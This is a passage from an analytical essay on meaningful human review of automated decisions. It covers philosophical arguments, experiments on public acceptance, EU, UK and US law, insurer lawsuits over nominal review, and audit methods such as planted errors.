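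*Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) argues that algorithms cannot give reasons. Language models now produce reasons fluently and answer objections to them, though these reasons may have little to do with how the model reached its output.

Huq mainly objects that the state often gives no reasons either. The US Supreme Court turns down most appeals without explanation, and trial judges rule on evidence the same way. He adds that a program does have reasons behind it, because people chose its goal, data and cut-off. They fixed those reasons in advance, so an official can't adjust them afterwards to suit a decision already made.

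But the designers' reasons explain why the town has an income limit and how the program applies it. They don't address the woman's point about her back pay, and the designers will never read her letter. Huq's objection succeeds only against requiring a person to sign every decision. A program could draft the first refusal, as long as the town stood by the stated reasons and someone with the power to change the result read the replies. The argument from reasons supports having that reader, who need not be the person who signed.

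### Exceptions and mercy

If the town's rule counts all the money that arrives in a month, refusing the woman is correct under the rule, but nobody who wrote it thought of late wages. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes that a decision-maker should rule out that a person is an exception before applying a rule drawn from data to them, and should take more care over this when the possible harm is greater.

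Mercy goes further by sparing someone a consequence that the rule rightly imposes. An official might waive a grieving man's late-filing penalty even though the penalty was meant for people who file late.

Huq thinks mercy is a poor foundation for a right, since nobody is entitled to it, and points out that it has become rare even in criminal justice. He also argues that lawmakers who choose a strict rule have chosen to ignore unusual facts. Unlike an order to "drive reasonably", a speed limit of 50 miles an hour leaves nothing to discuss. His most serious objection is that officials may be merciful mainly to people who remind them of themselves. According to some studies, racial disparities grew when American judges gained more freedom over sentences in 2005.

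The point about entitlement is weaker than it seems, because a right to have someone consider an exception isn't a right to receive one. Prisoners can ask for a pardon without being entitled to it. Discretion is the harder problem. The town could limit it by recording the reason for each exception and applying that reason to the next person paid late. That would make a good exception part of the rule, but it would do less for mercy, which responds to circumstances that may never recur.

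### Dignity

*Normative Challenges* also argues that a decision can violate human dignity when it treats people as mere objects. It says fully automated decisions differ from others because they usually consider no further information about the person's situation. The idea has legal force in Germany, where the Constitutional Court relied on dignity in 2006 to overturn a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances.

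Huq argues that "dignity" has too many meanings to settle the question. He cites a 2011 survey that found five in the opinions of US Supreme Court justices alone. He also doubts that people feel more respected by a human decision-maker. An applicant may have to expose her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a minute or two and may simply dislike her. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, find it easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. People on welfare face a lot of stigma, and some might prefer to deal with software for the same reason.

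This objection shows that a human decision isn't more dignified for everyone. It supports letting applicants choose between a human and a machine decision, not imposing a machine decision on those who find it degrading.

A related complaint is that machines judge people by the group they resemble. Huq illustrates what might be wrong with that by imagining a laptop whose screen is blue 90% of the time. One person believes it is blue because she has just seen it, and another because he knows the odds. If it turns out not to be blue, her mistake needs an explanation, such as poor eyesight, but his doesn't, because the odds allowed for it. Suppose a program accuses a woman of hiding income because 90% of people with files like hers have done so. Like the second person, the program relies on the odds, so it would have accused her whether or not she had hidden anything.

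Huq accepts that this is a weakness when the state assigns blame for something in the past. A penalty that falls on people whatever they did gives them no reason to behave well. But he regards deterrence as the state's interest and doubts that the individual has a complaint. The woman does seem to have one, since she could have avoided the accusation only by resembling other people. Still, an official who accuses her on a hunch about single mothers makes the same mistake, while a program that adds up her payslips does not. The problem is the kind of evidence used, so a human reviewer fixes it only by looking at different evidence.

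### A right to a good machine

Huq concludes that none of these arguments justifies a general right to a human decision, a version of which already exists in European data protection law. He tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. His proposal covers decisions that governments make in large numbers, with enough past data to support a prediction. He would keep machines away from decisions that call for moral judgment. Within those limits, the argument runs roughly as follows:

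1. People design, train and adjust every machine, so a right to a human decision can only mean that a person steps in after the machine has judged the case.
2. On suitable tasks, machines generally make fewer mistakes than people.
3. A person who steps in afterwards usually adds more mistakes than they remove.
4. Governments do more good by testing and improving the whole system than by reviewing single cases.
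5. The state therefore owes people a machine that doesn't rely on flawed data, meets the usual industry standards and respects due process, privacy and equality.

The first step is mostly a useful clarification that the dispute should be about what a late human contribution is good for.

Huq supports the claim that reviewers add mistakes with studies in which probation officers changed the results of risk assessments and made them less accurate. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did the same, but the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did not. Huq's premise holds where the machine is good and the reviewer has nothing to add, and he acknowledges that many government tools are not that good.

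The preference for fixing the system has a gap, because somebody first has to find out that the system is broken. Recipients of Robodebt demands and sub-postmasters who used Horizon knew that particular figures were wrong years before the organisations in charge admitted a general fault. Huq accepts that reviewing individual cases, alongside audits, might help to diagnose such faults.

Even a machine that satisfied Huq's conditions would misclassify some people. He argues that an error in Catherine Taylor's case doesn't by itself show that anyone wronged her. Criminal courts accept some wrongful convictions when they require proof beyond reasonable doubt instead of certainty, so the question should be whether the system that classified her was flawed. But criminal courts also let a convicted person appeal. Taylor cannot test a government's software, and being told that it works well for most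 people gives her no way to show that it failed in her case.

The two rights are compatible. The town could test its program every quarter and also employ someone to read replies from refused applicants. Both would draw on the same budget, which is a reason to compare their costs.

### What makes people accept a decision

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 German experiment in which people saw AI in public administration as more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them. Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Humans versus machines*, found that people accepted decisions by a human and an algorithm together about as readily as decisions by a human alone, and accepted decisions by an algorithm alone less readily.

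What the human does seems to matter. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied a system modelled on one that Amsterdam proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who rent out their homes, then recruited 223 people online and showed them a description of how a city might decide to send a warning letter. Some read that an AI system made the decision, and others that it flagged the property and a civil servant evaluated the result and decided.

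Participants rated the decision-maker on ability, benevolence and integrity. The civil servant's involvement accounted for about 32% of the variation in perceived ability, 18% in benevolence and 24% in integrity, which are large effects for a change of a few sentences. It also raised the fairness rating by about 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. Perceived ability could statistically account for all of this gain, and so could perceived integrity. Benevolence added nothing to fairness after controlling for the other two, and participants rated it below the midpoint even when a civil servant decided. This suggests that they cared more about the decision-maker's competence and integrity than about kindness.

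Two earlier studies, one by Yurrita's group, found no significant gain in perceived fairness from a human who only supervised the system. Yurrita and colleagues think their result may differ because their civil servant made the final decision. This fits the idea that people respond to real authority, but the participants only read that the civil servant had it, and they were judging somebody else's case.

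Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers which hiring systems they would rather be judged by. Each chose eight times between two systems whose features varied at random. This design, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature shifts choices on average.

| Feature of the hiring system | Increase in the chance of choosing it |
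|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 points |
| A person decides, with AI help, instead of AI alone | 27.2 points |
| A person re-examines a rejection on request | 15.6 points |
| The applicant can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| The applicant gets a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 points |

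The value people placed on an appeal hardly changed when the system made three times as many mistakes. If they valued an appeal only because it corrects mistakes, it should have been worth more to them. Wang and colleagues consider the result consistent with people valuing a fair procedure partly for its own sake, but they can't exclude other explanations. For instance, people may trust an appeal less when the employer's system is bad.

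Job seekers also valued human involvement that couldn't help applicants the AI had rejected, which should worry defenders of human review. In one type of system, the AI made suggestions and a person decided about everyone. In another, the AI screened applicants first and a person chose among those who passed. Nobody looked at the applications the AI had rejected, so for those applicants the second type was the same as having the AI decide alone. Yet job seekers preferred it to AI alone by 25.7 points, only 3 points less than for the first type. The descriptions were short, and people may not have thought them through, but real applicants seldom get longer ones.

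Observers may not want the same things as the people being judged. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, had about 9,000 people choose between decision-makers for pretrial release and for bank loans. Respondents gave the most weight to a low rate of crime or default and the least to the gap in error rates between white and minority people.

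### More trust, less accuracy

Adding a person to an automated system can make people more willing to use it but make its results worse. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, had 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, predict how American teenagers had ranked in a maths test. For each teenager, they saw nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject. They could take an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers chose estimates from the model and the person that were nearly identical.

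Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate unchanged. When they could adjust the estimate, they chose the model 7 percentage points more often and were more confident in the predictions they submitted. However, their average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. They changed 64% of the better estimates but only 60% of the worst ones, and made smaller changes to the worst.

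The loss of accuracy is small, and participants had little chance of finding the worst estimates. They saw only the nine facts the model used, so they could not tell a teenager who did far better than those facts suggest from one who did not. The researchers' summary on Oxford Law Blogs, *Putting a Human in the Loop*, suggests that people were less likely to adjust the model's estimates than a person's. In the full paper, they were equally likely to adjust both but made smaller changes to the model's.

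The participants were using the estimates, so the experiment shows what might win over the town's officials, not what the woman would think. It does show that the power to intervene can raise confidence without improving results. Participants also wanted that power for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, their average agreement that a human should always monitor algorithms that make important decisions was 75.

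### A reviewer who never changes anything

Suppose the town hires an official to review every refusal. Each letter ends with her name, and applicants say in surveys that they trust the process more, but she reviews 10,000 refusals in a year and changes none of them.

A reviewer's record of approving all 10,000 of a program's refusals doesn't alone show that the review is a sham. If the program made one mistake in 100,000 refusals, a perfect reviewer would probably find nothing to change. If it made mistakes in 2% of them, she approved about 200 wrong refusals. The town could test whether she catches mistakes by adding a few files with known errors to the ones she reviews.

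Even if a reviewer would have signed whatever the AI decided, a defender of human review might say that it still does some good. There is evidence that people value having a say even when it changes nothing. Wang and colleagues cite research from 1990 in which people judged a procedure fairer if they could speak, even when the decision had already been made. Fulay's *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 181 people in which an interactive display of other people's experiences made policy decisions seem more legitimate, although every participant met decisions that went against their own preferences.

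Neither finding justifies what the town does. Participants in Fulay's experiment learned something about why others disagreed with them, so they had a reason to think better of the decision. The town's applicants learn that an official reviewed their refusal, and they will take this to mean that she might have reversed it. That is false, and the town benefits from their believing it. They would probably lose their trust if the letter said that an official signs every refusal and never changes one.

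The false belief can also cost applicants money. Suppose 500 refusals are wrong, 40% of those applicants would normally appeal, and 80% of their appeals succeed. Then 160 people get their benefits. If the official's name reassures half of the people who would have appealed, so that they don't, only 80 get them. People trust the town's decisions more, but 80 more of them go without benefits they qualify for.

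The town would no longer be deceiving applicants if it told them exactly what the official does. For example, she might phone people to explain a refusal and help them find other support, without having any power over the decision. Some applicants would be glad of the call, but it would give them no reason to think the refusal was better founded.

### A reviewer who listens but errs more often

Suppose the program wrongly refuses 400 of 10,000 applicants, while an official who decides the same claims wrongly refuses 500. She talks to each applicant, explains her decision and considers what they say. Does treating applicants this way justify 100 more wrongful refusals?

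The difference may shrink once people respond to what she tells them, because an applicant who knows the reason for a refusal can show that it is wrong. If 30% of the people she wrongly refused got their decisions reversed this way, 350 mistakes would remain. If the program's letters, which give no reasons, led to reversals for only 10%, 360 would remain. Her conversations would then have made up for her lower accuracy, and choosing her over the program would not mean accepting more mistakes.

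If the gap remained, job seekers like those in Wang and colleagues' experiment would probably accept it. They valued a human decision about as much as a cut of 20 percentage points in wrongful rejections, and the gap here is one point. But they chose before anyone had rejected them. At least 100 people in the town would lose money that the program would have paid them, and an average preference doesn't show whether they would accept that loss.

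Those people might still have reason to accept the arrangement if they had chosen it knowing both error rates, and if they could reverse the harm afterwards. Arrears can make up for a late benefit payment, but the harm from a missed cancer often can't be undone, so a patient may reasonably want the more accurate reader to judge the scan and a doctor to listen and talk about the result.

A person's preference for human review does less to justify it when the mistakes harm other people. A defendant may well prefer being heard by a judge to being assessed by a risk score. But if the judge releases the wrong person, someone else is harmed, and nobody heard that victim before the decision. In Angelova and colleagues' study, bail judges' overrides did this kind of harm on average. A court that accepts such harm has to justify it to the public as well as to the defendant, and it can't do so by showing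 that the defendant was satisfied with the hearing.

In the benefits case, the applicants have good reason to trust the official, even though she makes more mistakes than the program, because what they tell her can lead her to pay them. There was no such reason to trust the first official, however accurate the program behind her was.

A town might refuse a woman's claim because of money she received, in a letter signed by an official who has reviewed the claim. That review gives her a reason to trust the refusal only if the official would have reversed it had she shown that the money was back pay, which the rules exclude. She might get the same letter, and trust it just as much, from an official who would have signed it anyway.

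## How law separates real review from nominal review

The woman who gets the town's letter can't tell whether the official who signed it could have changed the result. A court or regulator can make the town explain how its officials work. In Europe, her rights also depend partly on whether the official could have changed the result.

### Token reviewers under European data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone benefits or a loan can be such a decision. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must still let the person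 ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

A town could pay someone to click "approve" on every refusal and then claim that its decisions were not "solely" automated, and applicants would lose these protections. *Humanwashing*, whose title is modeled on "greenwashing," uses the term for language that makes a system look good by mentioning a human without showing what that person contributes. It also cites a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which the European Commission has since withdrawn. The directive excluded systems in which a human played a role, so companies had a reason to claim a human in the loop and leave the details vague.

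Europe's data protection authorities wrote in guidelines they revised in 2018 that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies the computer's results without any actual influence on them, the decision is still solely automated. A real reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

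The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that a specialist team then investigated. Two employees had to agree before a driver lost an account, and a third decided if they disagreed. A lower court had accepted this explanation in 2021, but the appeal court held that Uber had not shown the human involvement to be much more than symbolic. Nobody from the team had talked to the drivers in person, and Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications or knowledge.

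The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A rejected loan applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their credit score. SCHUFA refused to give details, arguing that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the lender would have to explain the score, and it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

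According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The Court of Justice therefore focused on how much the outcome depended on the score. Under that test, a score could count as an automated decision even if a careful bank clerk reviewed each application and nearly always agreed with the score because it was accurate. The test makes sense for deciding who owes the applicant an explanation, but it doesn't show that the clerk's review was nominal.

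Oddly, the woman can use Article 22 to demand that someone else look at her claim if the official signs without reading it, but not if the official examines it properly. In the second case, she may still have a right of appeal under benefits law.

The EU does not appear to have amended Article 22 of the GDPR, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording it as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so courts would still have to decide when a reviewer's role is only nominal.

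### The British test

The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person.

The Act loosened other parts of the rule. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they inform people, let them comment, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers can also make regulations that declare whether human involvement counts as meaningful in whole classes of cases. If they readily declared it meaningful, an office could pass the test without anyone checking what its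 reviewers do.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator, gives more concrete guidance on AI. It expects reviewers to check recommendations rather than routinely apply them, to have the authority and competence to go against them, and to weigh them alongside other factors. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated. *Humanwashing* argues that academics and suppliers rarely explain how an organisation can meet the demand for meaningful input.

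### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Data protection law mostly asks, after a decision, whether a person really took part in it. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for oversight before anyone uses the system. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for public benefits, hiring, credit and policing. Their suppliers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The supplier can build these measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that will use it. Either way, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

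- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely.

On automation bias, Article 14 requires the supplier only to enable reviewers to remain aware of it, and the supplier could argue that an on-screen warning does this. Awareness offers limited protection, since the doctors whom Qazi and colleagues misled with planted errors had all taken a course on evaluating AI output. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch.

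Article 26 of the Act also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A town would probably breach this duty if it gave the job to a temporary worker who had no power to pay a claim.

The strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in camera footage against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it. If each checker wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches, 4% would get past both when their mistakes were independent, but up to 20% would when the same resemblances fooled both. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate there, although a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest.

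None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, such as benefits and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that AI systems penalise the very person the Act relies on, because the model determines which corrections from a user count as normal and can leave the user no choice but to start over. McClune adds that nobody says who this person is or how to enforce the requirement. To show what the job is like, McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to grade the answers of OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. This is an anecdote, but it illustrates how a reviewer with competence and authority can still hand the review back to a machine when they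 have too much work.

### nH Predict and the one per cent target

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Two large US lawsuits about nominal review depend instead on what health insurers promised their customers.

One lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with a database of about six million others, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023.

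UnitedHealthcare's contracts stated that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions about care. The plaintiffs allege that the program made them instead. They also allege, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), that staff had to follow "rigid criteria" or risk losing their jobs. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline whatever the patient's doctor said.

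For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, a 1% target allows a difference of less than five hours. The target would be looser if naviHealth applied it to an employee's average, but then an extra week for one patient would have to be offset by shorter stays for others. In either case, an employee could have full authority on paper to depart from the projection and still have a strong reason not to.

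UnitedHealth disputes this account. In a 2023 statement quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), a spokesperson said the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide to tell families and care providers what help a patient may need. In court, the company has called the claim that nH Predict decides coverage a "faulty premise". If the reported target is accurate, it is hard to see why staff would face discipline for departing from a forecast that is only a guide.

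The lawsuit is also the source of the popular claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That is about two appeals per 1,000 denials, and their outcomes are weak evidence about the other 998 because people with the strongest cases are probably more likely to appeal. HEALTH CARE un-covered cites federal investigators who found that about 95% of the denied nursing-home stays that patients appealed were eventually approved, and 97% of those that naviHealth had processed. The small gap suggests that the high reversal rate is not specific to naviHealth, but it may equally mean that insurers in general refuse too much nursing care.

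In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. The judge did not decide whether the allegations are true. Patients normally have to finish a four-stage appeals process before suing. The judge waived this requirement because the company allegedly issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got near the last stage, so that no case could reach a court.

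The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) required UnitedHealth to give the plaintiffs documents on how it trained, evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommend coverage. UnitedHealth must also produce papers from its internal AI Review Board and documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions. The court did not require it to disclose nH Predict's source code or data, because they had no bearing on the contract claims, which concerned whether people had made the decisions.

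The records go back to 2017, so the plaintiffs can compare the company's practices before and after it adopted the program in July 2019. The court cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This fits the plaintiffs' account, but the company brought in naviHealth's staff and methods along with its program, so the increase alone doesn't show that the program was making the decisions.

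The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and set an expected trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. These dates may slip, because the court's September *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its answer and invited both sides to propose extensions.

### Cigna and 1.2 seconds per claim

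The other lawsuit concerns the insurer Cigna and its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") system. PxDx flags claims where the treatment does not match preset criteria for the patient's diagnosis, and Cigna's doctors sign off the denials. The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each and never opening the patients' files. These figures come from a 2023 ProPublica investigation. If they are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours in total on the requests. According to Courthouse News, ProPublica also reported that a single doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

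InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reports that Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied breaking employee benefits law and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Whether PxDx is an algorithm matters little here, since a clerk using a printed list of codes would raise the same question about whether a doctor had decided anything.

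A stronger defence would be that comparing two codes takes no medical judgment, so one second of review may be enough. Cigna has publicly described PxDx as a check on the codes for common, low-cost procedures that patients have already had. But Mondaq's *Federal court refuses to dismiss challenge* explains that the insurance plans required a "medical director" to decide what was medically necessary. If the comparison takes no medical judgment, Cigna has to show that a medical director used medical judgment at another point, or that these denials were not decisions about medical necessity.

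The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. A ruling at this stage decides only whether the allegations amount to a plausible case, according to Courthouse News. Three plaintiffs dropped out because Cigna said it had not used PxDx on their claims. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, and there is a parallel lawsuit in Connecticut. On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked to represent 3 million members, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

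Both cases could have failed at the start if the insurers had promised less. An insurer would be much harder to sue on this ground if its contract said that software might make the decision. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a doctor or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, whatever the contract says.

### The US military's standard

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, uses a looser test. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to *How the United States can take the lead in autonomous warfare*, an opinion column in The Blaze that defends the policy, the weapon's design must also limit each attack to a period and an area consistent with what commanders and operators intended. The column argues that the appropriate level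 of judgment depends on the place, so a commander might let a weapon attack any ship with a warship's signature in the Taiwan Strait during a war, but a person should authorise every shot in the middle of Tehran.

On this view, a commander exercises judgment by setting limits in advance, and nobody has to review individual targets. This may be reasonable where there are few civilians, but the word "appropriate" sets no minimum that an outsider could check against.

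In *The End of the Loop*, the Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) similarly objects that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no threshold for the quality of the human's involvement. Whether someone is in the loop also depends on how the process is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but is only monitoring it if the process is keeping a distance from the car in front. DiNapoli proposes "meaningful human control" as the standard, secured at several stages of developing and using a system, and identifies a regulatory gap for AI that helps develop targets. The Minab strike went wrong at that stage. Because Maven is software that proposes targets, and people approved and launched the missiles, a rule about autonomous weapons would hardly have applied to the outdated record.

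A presidential memorandum in early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. That period ended in early September, but no new version appears to be public yet. In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the existing definitions needed only an update, although people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

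The military's separate doctrine on choosing targets has already changed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a version that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine says that a human currently initiates actions, but it describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In Baum and Laux's terms, that would turn the person from a gate into a switch. The doctrine adds that the speed of warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas that call for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

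### What the tests leave out

A reviewer needs authority, competence, time, information and freedom from penalty to change a wrong decision. The rules and cases cover these unevenly:

| | Authority | Competence | Time | Information | Freedom from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Power to change the decision | Required | Not mentioned | All relevant data | Not mentioned |
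| UK Act of 2025, with the regulator's guidance | Power to go against the recommendation | Required | Not in the Act | Recommendation weighed with other factors | Not in the Act |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Power to override or stop the system | Competence and training | Only as "necessary support" | System's limits and how to read its output | Not mentioned |
| US insurance lawsuits | Contracts said doctors or clinical staff decide | A medical role | Cigna: 1.2 seconds alleged | Cigna: files allegedly unopened | UnitedHealth: discipline alleged |
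| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" human judgment | Trained operators | Limits on the attack's duration, not on the reviewer's haste | System status that operators can understand | Not mentioned |

The written rules are most specific about reviewers' authority and competence, which an organisation can document with a job description and a training certificate. They contain little about how much time reviewers get or whether they are penalised for overriding the AI, which are the main complaints in the American cases. Review by a trained official with full power to pay claims could look acceptable under several of these rules even if the official had 20 seconds per claim and a manager who disliked overrides.

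A regulator could still use the existing rules against such an office, because nobody can consider "all the relevant data" in a six-document file in 20 seconds. It is harder to interpret the rules as protecting officials from penalty, although a regulator could argue that an official who gets into trouble for using a power does not really have it.

### What records can show

An auditor who wants to know whether reviewers have authority can look at what happened to their last 100 overrides. If managers reversed most of them, the reviewers have authority in name only. To check whether reviewers had independent information, the auditor needs a log of the documents each reviewer opened before deciding, and has to confirm that at least one came from somewhere other than the AI system. Evidence of penalties for overriding the system can be found in targets, pay rules and disciplinary files, as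 the Minnesota court recognised. That evidence is especially strong if overrides became rare soon after a new target took effect while the system stayed the same.

Review time is the easiest condition to measure, but it is better evidence that review didn't happen than that it did. An average of 1.2 seconds proves that nobody read the files. Longer times are less conclusive because an official can leave a file open without reading it, so an average of six minutes doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the cases. Averages can also hide a batch of 50 signatures in one minute, so the auditor should look at the times for individual cases.

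The AI Act will require some of these records. Organisations will have to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, and for remote biometric identification the logs must identify the people who verified each match. The logs don't have to show how long those people looked or whether one of them saw the other's answer before giving their own.

Many people would start with the override rate, but a low one proves nothing on its own. Suppose three offices each decide 10,000 claims, and in each the officials override the machine 100 times, or 1%:

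| | Machine's mistakes | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Office B | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Office C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 200 |

Offices A, B and C have identical override rates, but the officials in A catch every mistake, those in B miss nine out of ten, and those in C do only harm. If a regulator demanded a rate of 5%, the officials in office A would have to overturn 400 correct decisions to reach it. *Humanwashing* advises suspicion when a human has "no evident effect" on decisions. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the review is nominal.

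The auditor can tell the offices apart by planting errors. The town could put 30 files with known mistakes into an official's normal work and count how many the official corrects. If the official corrects none, the true catch rate for mistakes like these is probably below 10%, since someone who caught 10% would miss all 30 only about 4% of the time. If the official corrects 24, the rate is probably between 60% and 90%. The town could measure the false-override rate in the same way by planting proposals it has verified as correct.

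Planted errors can mislead too. They have to resemble the machine's real mistakes, because an official may easily spot a misspelt name and still miss a wrongly averaged income. If the town plants many of them, officials will come to expect mistakes and look harder than usual. The town also has to intercept the planted refusals before the letters go out. Still, of these records, only the results of planted errors show directly whether a reviewer would have noticed a mistake.

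Which side has to produce the evidence makes a large difference. In Amsterdam, the court counted Uber's failure to explain its reviewers' qualifications against the company. In Minnesota, the patients had to ask a court for UnitedHealth's records, and the court did not order the company to hand them over until more than two years after they sued.

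## Alternatives to approving every case

The rules and lawsuits about nominal review mostly concern a person who approves each decision, but an organisation can also give its reviewers other work. At six minutes a claim, the town's officials need 1,000 hours to review 10,000 claims. They could spend that time on doubtful claims, on complaints or on checking the program itself. Suppose the program gets 200 of the 10,000 claims wrong, and the officials catch 40% of the mistakes in the claims they review and wrongly change 3% of the correct decisions.

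### Reviewing only the doubtful claims

The program could flag the 1,000 claims it is least sure about for the officials to review. If these contain half of its mistakes, the formula for errors after review gives:

| What the officials review | Mistakes nobody reviews | Mistakes they miss | Right answers they spoil | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 0 | 120 | 294 | 414 |
| No claims | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
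| The 1,000 flagged claims | 100 | 60 | 27 | 187 |

Reviewing the flagged claims helps because the program gets 10% of them wrong, and these officials correct more mistakes than they introduce when the program's error rate is above about 7%. The program gets only 1.1% of the other 9,000 claims wrong. If the officials reviewed those as well, they would correct 40 more mistakes but change 267 right answers to wrong ones.

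The town avoids 13 mistakes for 100 hours of work, but only if the program flags the claims it is most likely to get wrong. If it flagged 1,000 claims at random, they would contain about 20 mistakes. The officials would correct 8 of those but introduce 29 new ones, raising the total from 200 to 221. For review to reduce mistakes, the flagged claims must contain at least 70 of the 200. A language model may not flag claims that accurately, since Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was much the same whether it was right or wrong. The town can test its program by rechecking a few hundred flagged and unflagged claims.

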